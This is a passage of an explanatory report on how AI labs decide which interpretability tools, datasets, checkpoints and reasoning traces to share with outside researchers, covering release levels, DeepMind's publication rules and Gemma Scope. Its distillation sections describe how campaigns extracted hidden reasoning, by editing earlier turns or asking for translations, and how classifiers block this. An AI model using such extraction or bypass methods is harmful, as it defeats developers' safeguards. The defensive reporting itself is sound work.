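# How AI labs decide which internal research artifacts to release to outside researchers

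## What research artifacts are and the ways a lab can share them

A research artifact is any usable product of research other than the paper that reports it, such as code, a dataset, a trained tool or the weights of a model. AI labs, the companies and institutes that build large AI models, make many of them. Some are by-products of building a commercial model. Researchers build others only for experiments. Examples include a small network that sorts a model's internal states into readable parts and a model deliberately trained to misbehave. For each artifact, the lab decides who outside may use it and in what form.

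Outside researchers want artifacts because they often cannot repeat the work or build on it from a paper alone. Labs weigh this need against the risk that an artifact might help competitors or people with harmful aims, and against the privacy of anyone whose words are in the data.

### Weights, activations and training stages

A language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the full set of weights can run, copy and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because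 most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model then produces a list of numbers for each token. These numbers depend on the text, whereas the model's weights stay the same. Recording activations requires either a copy of the weights or a developer willing to do the recording. A customer of a closed model normally has neither and gets only the finished text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations.

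Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that earn a high score.

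### The main kinds of artifact

Interpretability tools help researchers understand activations. A single activation mixes many features, which are patterns the model learned in training, and its individual units do not correspond to single features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents an activation using a few features out of many thousands. Its encoder converts the activation into feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once.

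In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers don't specify in advance which features an SAE should find, so they work out a feature's meaning by reading the passages that activate it.

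A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, so that researchers can trace how features at one layer give rise to features at the next. An attribution graph is a diagram of those influences for a single output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into ordinary text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text.

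A probe is a much simpler artifact, a small classifier that researchers train on activations, using examples with known answers, to detect one property, such as deception or a harmful request. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes on individual SAE features. They used 61 yes-or-no tasks to check whether the SAEs had recovered the features they expected, such as a text's sentiment or language.

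An activation dataset is a stored collection of activations, usually with the text that produced them. It saves other researchers from having to run the model themselves, but it can be enormous. To train one family of SAEs, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which its *Gemma Scope* (2024) compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

Other artifacts come out of model training. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a judge preferred. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and those scores guide the training of another model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability or a fault first appeared. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. The name comes from biology,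 where it means a species kept for study, such as the fruit fly. Since researchers know what the fault is, they can test whether a detection method finds it.

### Degrees of release

Most writing on release deals with whole models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The best-known staged release was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while studying possible harms. Stability AI also began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

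Solaiman also separated the model from its accompanying material. Training data, evaluation results and documentation help outsiders analyse risks, but developers may withhold them over concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy. Training code and settings help outsiders reproduce the model, and developers may withhold them over concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse.

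Research artifacts need a scale of their own, because a tool and the model it belongs to can differ in openness. A lab can choose among these:

- nothing, so that outsiders may not even know the artifact exists;
- a paper only;
- code, with which others can make their own version;
- a trained tool for someone else's open model;
- a trained tool for the lab's own open model;
- supervised access, in which outsiders study the lab's material under its rules without receiving a copy;
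- full public release of the artifact and everything needed to use it.

These ways of sharing can be ranked only roughly by how much access they give. For example, supervised access may let a few people examine a closed model in more depth than anyone can examine a small open model with a public tool.

Researchers who can download an artifact may still be unable to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued that people had confused availability with access, which also depends on money, technical skill, documentation and licences. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but they estimated that running it required at least eight processors costing about $25,000 each. They also noted that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions, so outsiders have to infer much of the reasoning from what labs have published and withheld.

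### One sparse autoencoder at each level

Suppose a lab has trained an SAE on a closed model. If the lab publishes nothing, its staff can use the SAE, but outsiders cannot check, reuse or misuse it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is close to the paper-only level. Templeton and colleagues explained their method, gave the sizes of the SAEs and showed samples of text that activated particular features. They described Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they left out the model's size and the units on certain plots. Readers can judge whether the samples fit a feature's label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", but cannot run the SAE on a new sentence. Universities and rival labs can reuse the method equally well.

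Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4, a closed model. They published their code, a set of SAEs for the small version of GPT-2, and a viewer for browsing the features of both models, but not the GPT-4 SAE itself. If OpenAI had published only the code, outsiders could still have trained SAEs on any open model, but they would have had to pay for the training themselves.

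Outsiders can check some of the paper's findings more easily than others. The paper found that an SAE that keeps only the few strongest features and sets the rest to zero disturbs the model's predictions less than older designs do. The published comparison used GPT-2 small, so others can repeat it. The paper also found that when the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Outsiders would need OpenAI's help to repeat that measurement.

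Releasing a trained tool for another developer's open model saves outsiders from training their own. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Belrose and colleagues (2025) published transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. If a lab did the same with its SAE method, outsiders could test every feature on text of their choice, and the lab would not have to release anything from its closed model. Users could also strengthen or suppress features to change the open model's behaviour, for good or harmful purposes. But anyone with the weights can already retrain the model to drop its safeguards, so the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible, is probably small.

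Some labs have open models of their own and can build the tool for those, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Google DeepMind did with its Gemma models. Outsiders can use it in much the same ways. In both cases, they still don't know whether their findings also hold for the closed model.

Under supervised access, visitors could run the original SAE on the original model inside the lab's systems and test the published claims directly, while the lab watched for misuse. They would leave without a copy, so they could not build on the SAE elsewhere. Full public release would mean publishing the SAE together with the closed model's weights. Outsiders could then check everything, but they could also misuse the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so the lab could not reverse the decision.

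### Why a tool needs its model

If the lab published the SAE but kept the model private, outsiders would have almost nothing to work with. The encoder takes an activation as its input, and people without the weights have no activations to put in. They could compare the numbers inside the SAE to see which features resemble one another. They would also learn the length of the model's activations from the SAE's dimensions, which is a clue to the model's size.

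Activations from a different model are no substitute. A feature corresponds to a direction in the activations at one layer of one model. Another model's directions will be arranged differently, and its activations will often have a different number of dimensions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a smaller model's SAE on a larger model from the same family. They fitted a simple map between the two models' activations, translated the larger model's activations into the smaller model's form, applied the SAE and translated the result back.

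Fitting the map required activations from both models, so the method can't be used with a closed model. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they could cover only part of that model's larger space. They were more useful as a starting point for further training, which in one pair of small models reached high accuracy with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

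An SAE trained on one version of a model can also work well on another version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took SAEs trained on the base version of a language model called Dream-7B and inserted them into the version trained to follow instructions. These SAEs worked almost exactly as well as ones trained on the instruction-following version, except at the deepest layer. Researchers generally use separate SAEs for unrelated models, as *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) did for each of its Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

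### Checking a claim, extending a method, studying a model

Whether a release is enough depends on what outsiders want to do. To check a claim, they need the artifacts that produced it or close equivalents. Public tools also let them test assumptions that a whole field shares. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs and transcoders from Google DeepMind to test how much more interpretable such tools are than a model's own components, and found little improvement. A shortage of public tools limited the work, as the researchers knew of no public transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Pythia-70M in October 2025.

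Researchers may need fewer artifacts to extend a method if they have an open model to try it on. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) followed a recipe that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published the same year. It built NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so its experiments needed no access to a closed model. It also added tests, such as identifying a blogger's age group or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

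Studying a particular model is the hardest aim to serve. A regulator that wants to know what goes on inside a commercial chatbot will learn little from an SAE for Llama. Solaiman and colleagues cite interpretability as an example of research that often requires the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigating AI systems after an incident, says that only investigators with the weights, checkpoints and training data can use the full range of internal techniques, and that such an investigator is typically the model's owner.

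## Internal review, embargoes and commercial secrecy

Researchers outside a lab can study a closed model's SAEs, checkpoints or reward models only if the lab decides to share them. Labs say little about how they make these decisions, and most of the evidence is about papers. That evidence is still relevant to artifacts because a lab usually publishes a tool together with the paper that explains it, so a rule that delays the paper will probably delay the tool too.

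AI research used to be less secretive. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes the open sharing of software as routine and expected. It examines researchers who tried other ways of sharing because they feared their work would do harm. Commercial labs also have to consider their competitors.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

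In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI research lab, DeepMind, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the report.

In the process they described, a researcher who wants to publish a paper often has to convince several members of staff that publication is worthwhile. If the paper counts as "strategic" and concerns generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), DeepMind holds it for six months. Some papers never come out, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, a trade-press summary of the report. Another summary, Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes having to convince staff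 as a formal requirement for multiple approvals. These accounts don't identify the reviewers or explain what makes a paper strategic.

Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers with ideas that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. A six-month delay makes sense for a new method because it lets Google use the method first, but it makes less sense for an unflattering comparison, which gives rivals nothing to copy. Withholding a comparison protects Google's reputation and sales, and leaves customers and other researchers with a more favorable impression of the model.

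Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* (2025), a blog summary of the same report, mentions two papers that DeepMind allegedly blocked. One compared Gemini's abilities unfavorably with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and DeepMind may have blocked it to avoid seeming combative. DeepMind responded that it follows responsible disclosure, which means that researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. That would justify delaying the paper but not blocking it permanently.

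One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI then built ChatGPT on it and took an early lead over Google. This history gives companies a strong argument for secrecy, but it also gives everyone else an argument for openness, since so much later work depended on the publication.

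DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but disputed what the change meant. It said that researchers now learn early which work they can publish, so they waste less effort, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. But a lab could publish that many and still hold back the few that outsiders would find most useful.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, confirmed the general trend on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies could no longer share some things as openly because of commercial pressure. He called this a shame but understandable, and thought the retreat from open research had slowed AI progress.

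People at other top labs tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy made no difference to progress, because staff change employers so often that companies might as well publish. If they are right, the big labs learn one another's methods through hiring, and secrecy would mainly hurt universities and independent groups, which can't hire people away from Google.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind made it widely available to scientists. However, the reported embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, so it isn't clear that it would apply to a scientific tool of this kind.

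### Did the rules drive researchers away?

ITdaily reports that the restrictions were the direct reason some people left. One anonymous source told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer" for a researcher.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, an August 2026 Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), connected the rules to a much broader decline in DeepMind's ability to hire and keep technical staff. The article draws on an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the careers of technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

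Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers added that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research.

The hiring figures are weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, because they compare 2023 with 2026 and much else changed in between. In 2023, for example, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and turned the combined lab towards products. With only two dates, the figures also can't show whether departures sped up after the rules came in.

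Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other explanations: large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported further strains, including a dispute with staff over defence contracts and three missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

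Where people went after leaving DeepMind doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their main models closed, so someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would have had little reason to go there. Zeki used public information about jobs, which doesn't show whose papers DeepMind had blocked. A better test would be whether scientists whose papers were blocked left at a higher rate than their colleagues.

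### Stated policies at other organisations

When OpenAI adopted its charter, a statement of principles, in 2018, it published most of its research. In the charter, it expected that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The passage doesn't mention competition as a reason to publish less.

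OpenAI also reviews what its staff publish. Miles Brundage, who led its work on preparing for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024, saying in part that the publishing constraints were too strict. Brundage had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry. Because Brundage worked on policy and safety, this complaint is more telling than one from a scientist with a secret training method.

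Anthropic can have more than one reason for withholding details. Templeton and colleagues wrote that Claude 3 Sonnet was kept proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons, and readers can't tell whether either would have been enough by itself.

A company may also release one kind of artifact and withhold another. Meta let anyone download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B but did not publish the model's training data.

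By contrast, Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, routinely publishes checkpoints, code and training logs. In November 2026 it restated its commitment to making AI research widely accessible, and it tells prospective staff, "We're not here to make profits". If another organisation builds a better model from this material, Ai2 loses no customers and can count the result as a success. It points to independent researchers who have used its artifacts to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge in its models.

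Ai2's example shows that labs can publish this kind of material if they want to. The five models Ai2 released that November are small by current standards, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, so the example is weaker evidence of what a non-profit would do with a model as powerful as the best commercial ones.

None of these statements gives outside researchers a procedure for requesting an artifact or a way to predict the answer, which fits what Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025.

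### What a rival could learn from each kind of artifact

The commercial risk depends heavily on the type of artifact. The table below assumes that a lab made each artifact from its own closed model. It includes reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a task before answering.

| Artifact | What a rival could learn or reuse |
|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder | Little beyond a clue to the model's size, since the tool needs the model's weights. |
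| Attribution graph | How the model arrived at one particular output. |
| NLA | Possibly much of the closed model itself, if the lab built the NLA by fine-tuning copies of it. |
| Probe | Which property the lab tries to detect, and at which layer. |
| Stored activations | The model's internal response to each text, which the rival could train its own model to imitate. |
| Reward model | The lab's standard for a good answer, ready for use in training. |
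| Preference data | Examples of that standard, which the rival could use to train a reward model of its own. |
| Checkpoints | Working copies of the model, and a record of how it changed during training. |
| Training code, data and logs | Much of the recipe for building a similar model. |
| Model organism | A working copy of the model with a fault added, which further training might remove. |
| Reasoning traces | Worked examples for teaching another model to solve the same problems. |

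An SAE, a probe or an attribution graph does little to help a rival build a better product. Reward models, preference data and reasoning traces are much more sensitive, because a rival can use them directly in training. Checkpoints and model organisms are even more sensitive, because they include the weights.

Most of these concerns are smaller if the lab builds the artifact on a model that is already open. A probe for an open model reveals nothing about the lab's commercial model, although the paper describing the probe may still contain a useful method. Preference data is an exception, because it can reveal the lab's standards whichever model wrote the answers.

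### Distillation

Labs worry about rivals training on their models' outputs because this already happens even when labs release no research artifacts. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, collects its answers, and fine-tunes a second, usually weaker model, called the student, to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make versions that are smaller and cheaper to run. A competitor needs only an account to do the same with another lab's model.

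In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic said the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

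These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors. It based them on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and outsiders can't easily check that evidence.

The smallest of the three campaigns is the most relevant to artifact release. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, so that Claude acted as a reward model for DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. If the account is accurate, a rival made some effort to get substitutes for two artifacts that Anthropic had not released, and would presumably have wanted the originals.

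Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) described further measures. It defined distillation attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission, and said they let companies imitate the best models for a fraction of the time and cost. It also argued that the attacks are a safety problem, because companies have released models built this way without comparably strong safeguards. The commercial and safety arguments both support the policy, so it's hard to know how much each contributes to it.

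*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu Chao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, gives figures for how much distillers gain from full reasoning traces compared with summaries. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8%.

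OpenAI ran a similar comparison using coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact reasoning again did better than those trained on summaries.

Both results support the view that full traces are worth protecting, but they don't show how much distillation helps overall. Anthropic's second student still reached 71.8%, and the figures don't include a student trained without any help from Claude, so readers can't tell how much of either score came from distillation.

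Xu explains that Anthropic has three kinds of defence against distillation. The first limits access to reasoning traces. Accounts opened after 31 August 2026 that connect through the programming interface (API) can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with its newest models, which distillers had done to extract hidden reasoning. The second is a set of classifiers that detect and block extraction attempts, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning into another language. The third makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive, through stricter usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

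Anthropic told Reuters that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). This figure measures the text that leaves Anthropic's systems, not how much weaker the distillers' models became.

OpenAI has taken similar steps. In September 2026, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

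Some commentators think the labs overstate the problem. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's February accusations, raised the same question about Chinese models' progress.

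Labs' behaviour suggests they take the threat seriously nonetheless. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of business from distillers. A company that turns away paying customers to protect its model's reasoning is unlikely to publish that reasoning or the preference data behind the model.

Outside researchers lost access to Gemini's reasoning traces when Google stopped showing them to users, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Early research on how models reason had used these traces.

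### Whether safety work gets through more easily

Labs might be expected to release safety tools more readily than work that makes models more capable, because safety tools seldom give a rival a commercial advantage and a lab may benefit if its competitors' models are safer too. OpenAI anticipated this pattern in its charter. DeepMind's embargo reportedly applies to strategic work on generative AI, and the company has published a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models.

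Anthropic's account of its distillation defences is another example of sharing protective work. Distillers can read it too, but Anthropic wanted to persuade other companies to adopt similar measures. Xu reports that the company feared distillers would otherwise move to a less protected model. Publishing the account therefore also served Anthropic's commercial interests.

Labs have also restricted some safety-related work. DeepMind reportedly blocked a security research paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities. Brundage found OpenAI's rules too restrictive for work on policy and safety. OpenAI kept its GPT-4 sparse autoencoder (SAE) private.

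These cases better support a narrower claim. Labs seem willing to share safety methods, and tools for open models, but are more guarded about artifacts from their closed models and findings that might embarrass them or start a quarrel with a competitor. The evidence is thin even for this claim, because outsiders see the work that passed review and only a few of the refusals. Testing it properly would require knowing how many safety and capability proposals a lab considered and how many of each it turned down.

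Reasoning traces are the hardest case for the idea that labs release artifacts that are useful for safety. O'Shei objects to OpenAI's restrictions, arguing that a trace, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Users who can't see the trace may let the process run longer before they notice a fault. But traces would also help a competitor train a model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to restrict them.

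## Interpretability tools built on a lab's own open models

Google DeepMind and Alibaba have released large collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen respectively. Unusually, the DeepMind team that built the SAEs had come to doubt how useful they were before it published its largest collection.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An activation is a list of n numbers, and an SAE describes it with M features, where M is much larger than n. In Gemma 3 1B, n is 1,152, and DeepMind's SAEs for that model have between about 16,000 and a million features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the formulas. The encoder calculates the features' strengths, f, from the activation, x:

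f = JumpReLU(Ex + b)

E is a table of weights with one row for each feature, and b is a list of adjustments. Together they give each feature a score, z. JumpReLU compares this score with a threshold, θ, which training sets separately for each feature:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, a list of n numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed list, c. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

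Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared difference between the original activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (4, 1), and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Let b and c be zero, and let each row of E equal the corresponding feature's direction. The three scores are 4, 1 and −1.6. If every threshold is 0.5, only the first two features are active. The decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1), which equals x, so the loss is 0 + 2λ.

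If the second feature's threshold is raised to 1.5, only the first feature is active, the decoder returns (4, 0), and the loss is 1 + λ. When λ is 0.5, the loss is 1 with two features and 1.5 with one, so training favours keeping both. When λ is 2, the losses are 4 and 3, so training favours dropping the second feature. This makes the description simpler, but the SAE loses part of the activation.

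JumpReLU leaves the first feature's strength at 4. Older SAEs penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, which also weakened features that should stay active. OpenAI's TopK design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so it needs no thresholds.

Counting active features makes an SAE harder to train, because a slight change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same and so gives no indication of which way to move the threshold. McDougall and colleagues used an approximation that smooths out the jump at the threshold. They also set a target for the number of active features and added a penalty that grew with the distance from that target.

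### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in July 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features, although DeepMind said many of these probably overlapped. Earlier researchers had mostly studied tiny models or a single layer of a larger one. Gemma Scope covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, so researchers could study how features change from one layer to the next.

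Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists the contents. Every layer has SAEs for three places:

- the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens;
- the output of the MLP, a step that processes each token separately;
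- the residual stream, the running total to which each step adds its output.

At each place, users can choose an SAE with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and with few or many of them active at a time. Four layers of each model have more options.

The suite also includes transcoders for every layer. They predict the MLP's output, y, from its input, x:

ŷ = Df + c + Sx

The extra term, Sx, is a skip connection. It models the part of the MLP's output that is linear in the input, and the features model the rest.

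Some features are spread over several layers, and single-layer transcoders represent them poorly. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced, represent them better by covering many layers at once, and they produce simpler attribution graphs. DeepMind trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so training them for larger models would have taken much more compute.

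The chat versions are useful for studying refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The first Gemma Scope included some SAEs for a chat model, but DeepMind had trained them on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. For Gemma Scope 2, the team further trained its base-model SAEs on conversations, using prompts from public datasets and answers from the Gemma models.

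### What the release saves outsiders

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. That is about five times as much data as the first Gemma Scope needed. The five sizes of Gemma 3 total about 44 billion parameters, so the tools are far larger than the models they describe. At two cents per gigabyte per month, close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage, storing 110 petabytes would cost about $2.2 million a month.

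Training these tools also takes a lot of computation. The first Gemma Scope took about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind said the cost of training a full suite was the main obstacle to this research outside industry, and hoped that releasing the weights would help remove it.

Using one of these SAEs takes little compute by comparison. The smallest SAE for Gemma 3 1B has about 38 million parameters and fits easily on a laptop. DeepMind released the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the documentation for one of the chat models, recommends SAEs of medium sparsity with about 64,000 or 256,000 features.

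### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma 3 includes no such models, so the two companies' suites partly complement each other.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
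| Versions | Mostly base | Base and chat | Six base, one chat |
| Places in each layer | Three, plus transcoders | Three, plus transcoders | Residual stream only |
| Limit on active features | A threshold for each feature | A threshold for each feature | The strongest 50 or 100 |
| Main training text | Private | Private | Private |

Outsiders can use Qwen-Scope's SAEs but can't recreate them exactly, because the training text is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes this, and also notes that Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models while people mostly use chat models. The paper's own SAEs are trained on public text and cover the chat versions of Qwen3. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that Alibaba left unusually large activations out of the training but didn't publish the cut-off.

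Alibaba presents its SAEs as tools for developing models as well as for studying them. One use is steering, in which a researcher changes an activation while the model is running:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Adding 3 times the second direction to the activation (4, 1) from the earlier example gives (4, 4). The model then continues its calculation as if the second feature had been much stronger. A negative α weakens the feature.

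In one case, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. This one example doesn't show how often the method works. The team also used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features during training to discourage unwanted language switching and endless repetition.

Neither company has released such tools for its closed models, so only Google can check whether outsiders' findings about Gemma 3 also apply to Gemini.

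### What outsiders learned with the tools

Most people who use these SAEs rely on labels, because nobody can inspect millions of features by hand. A language model writes each label after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the website Neuronpedia publishes the labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features labelled for a topic respond to that topic in other languages.

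Karne, a researcher at Columbia University, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne chose features whose labels described a topic and that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Karne then tested whether the same features were active on other versions of the sentence.

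The table gives the percentage of cases in which a feature was inactive at layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

| Version of the sentence | Missed |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

For instance, a feature labelled "political leaders" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a leader named Hu. The differences were smaller in earlier layers. At layer 16, features missed 14.8% of the English paraphrases and 21.0% of the Serbian sentences.

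Karne's method of choosing features favours English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian may be smaller than it looks. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, since Karne used neither to select features. Someone who watches for a feature labelled "deception" could therefore miss deceptive text in a less common language, and the label wouldn't show this limitation. Comparing the languages in full required SAEs for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, and a lone researcher could hardly have trained those SAEs.

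In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, one each for logical reasoning, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. Chopra then compared activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

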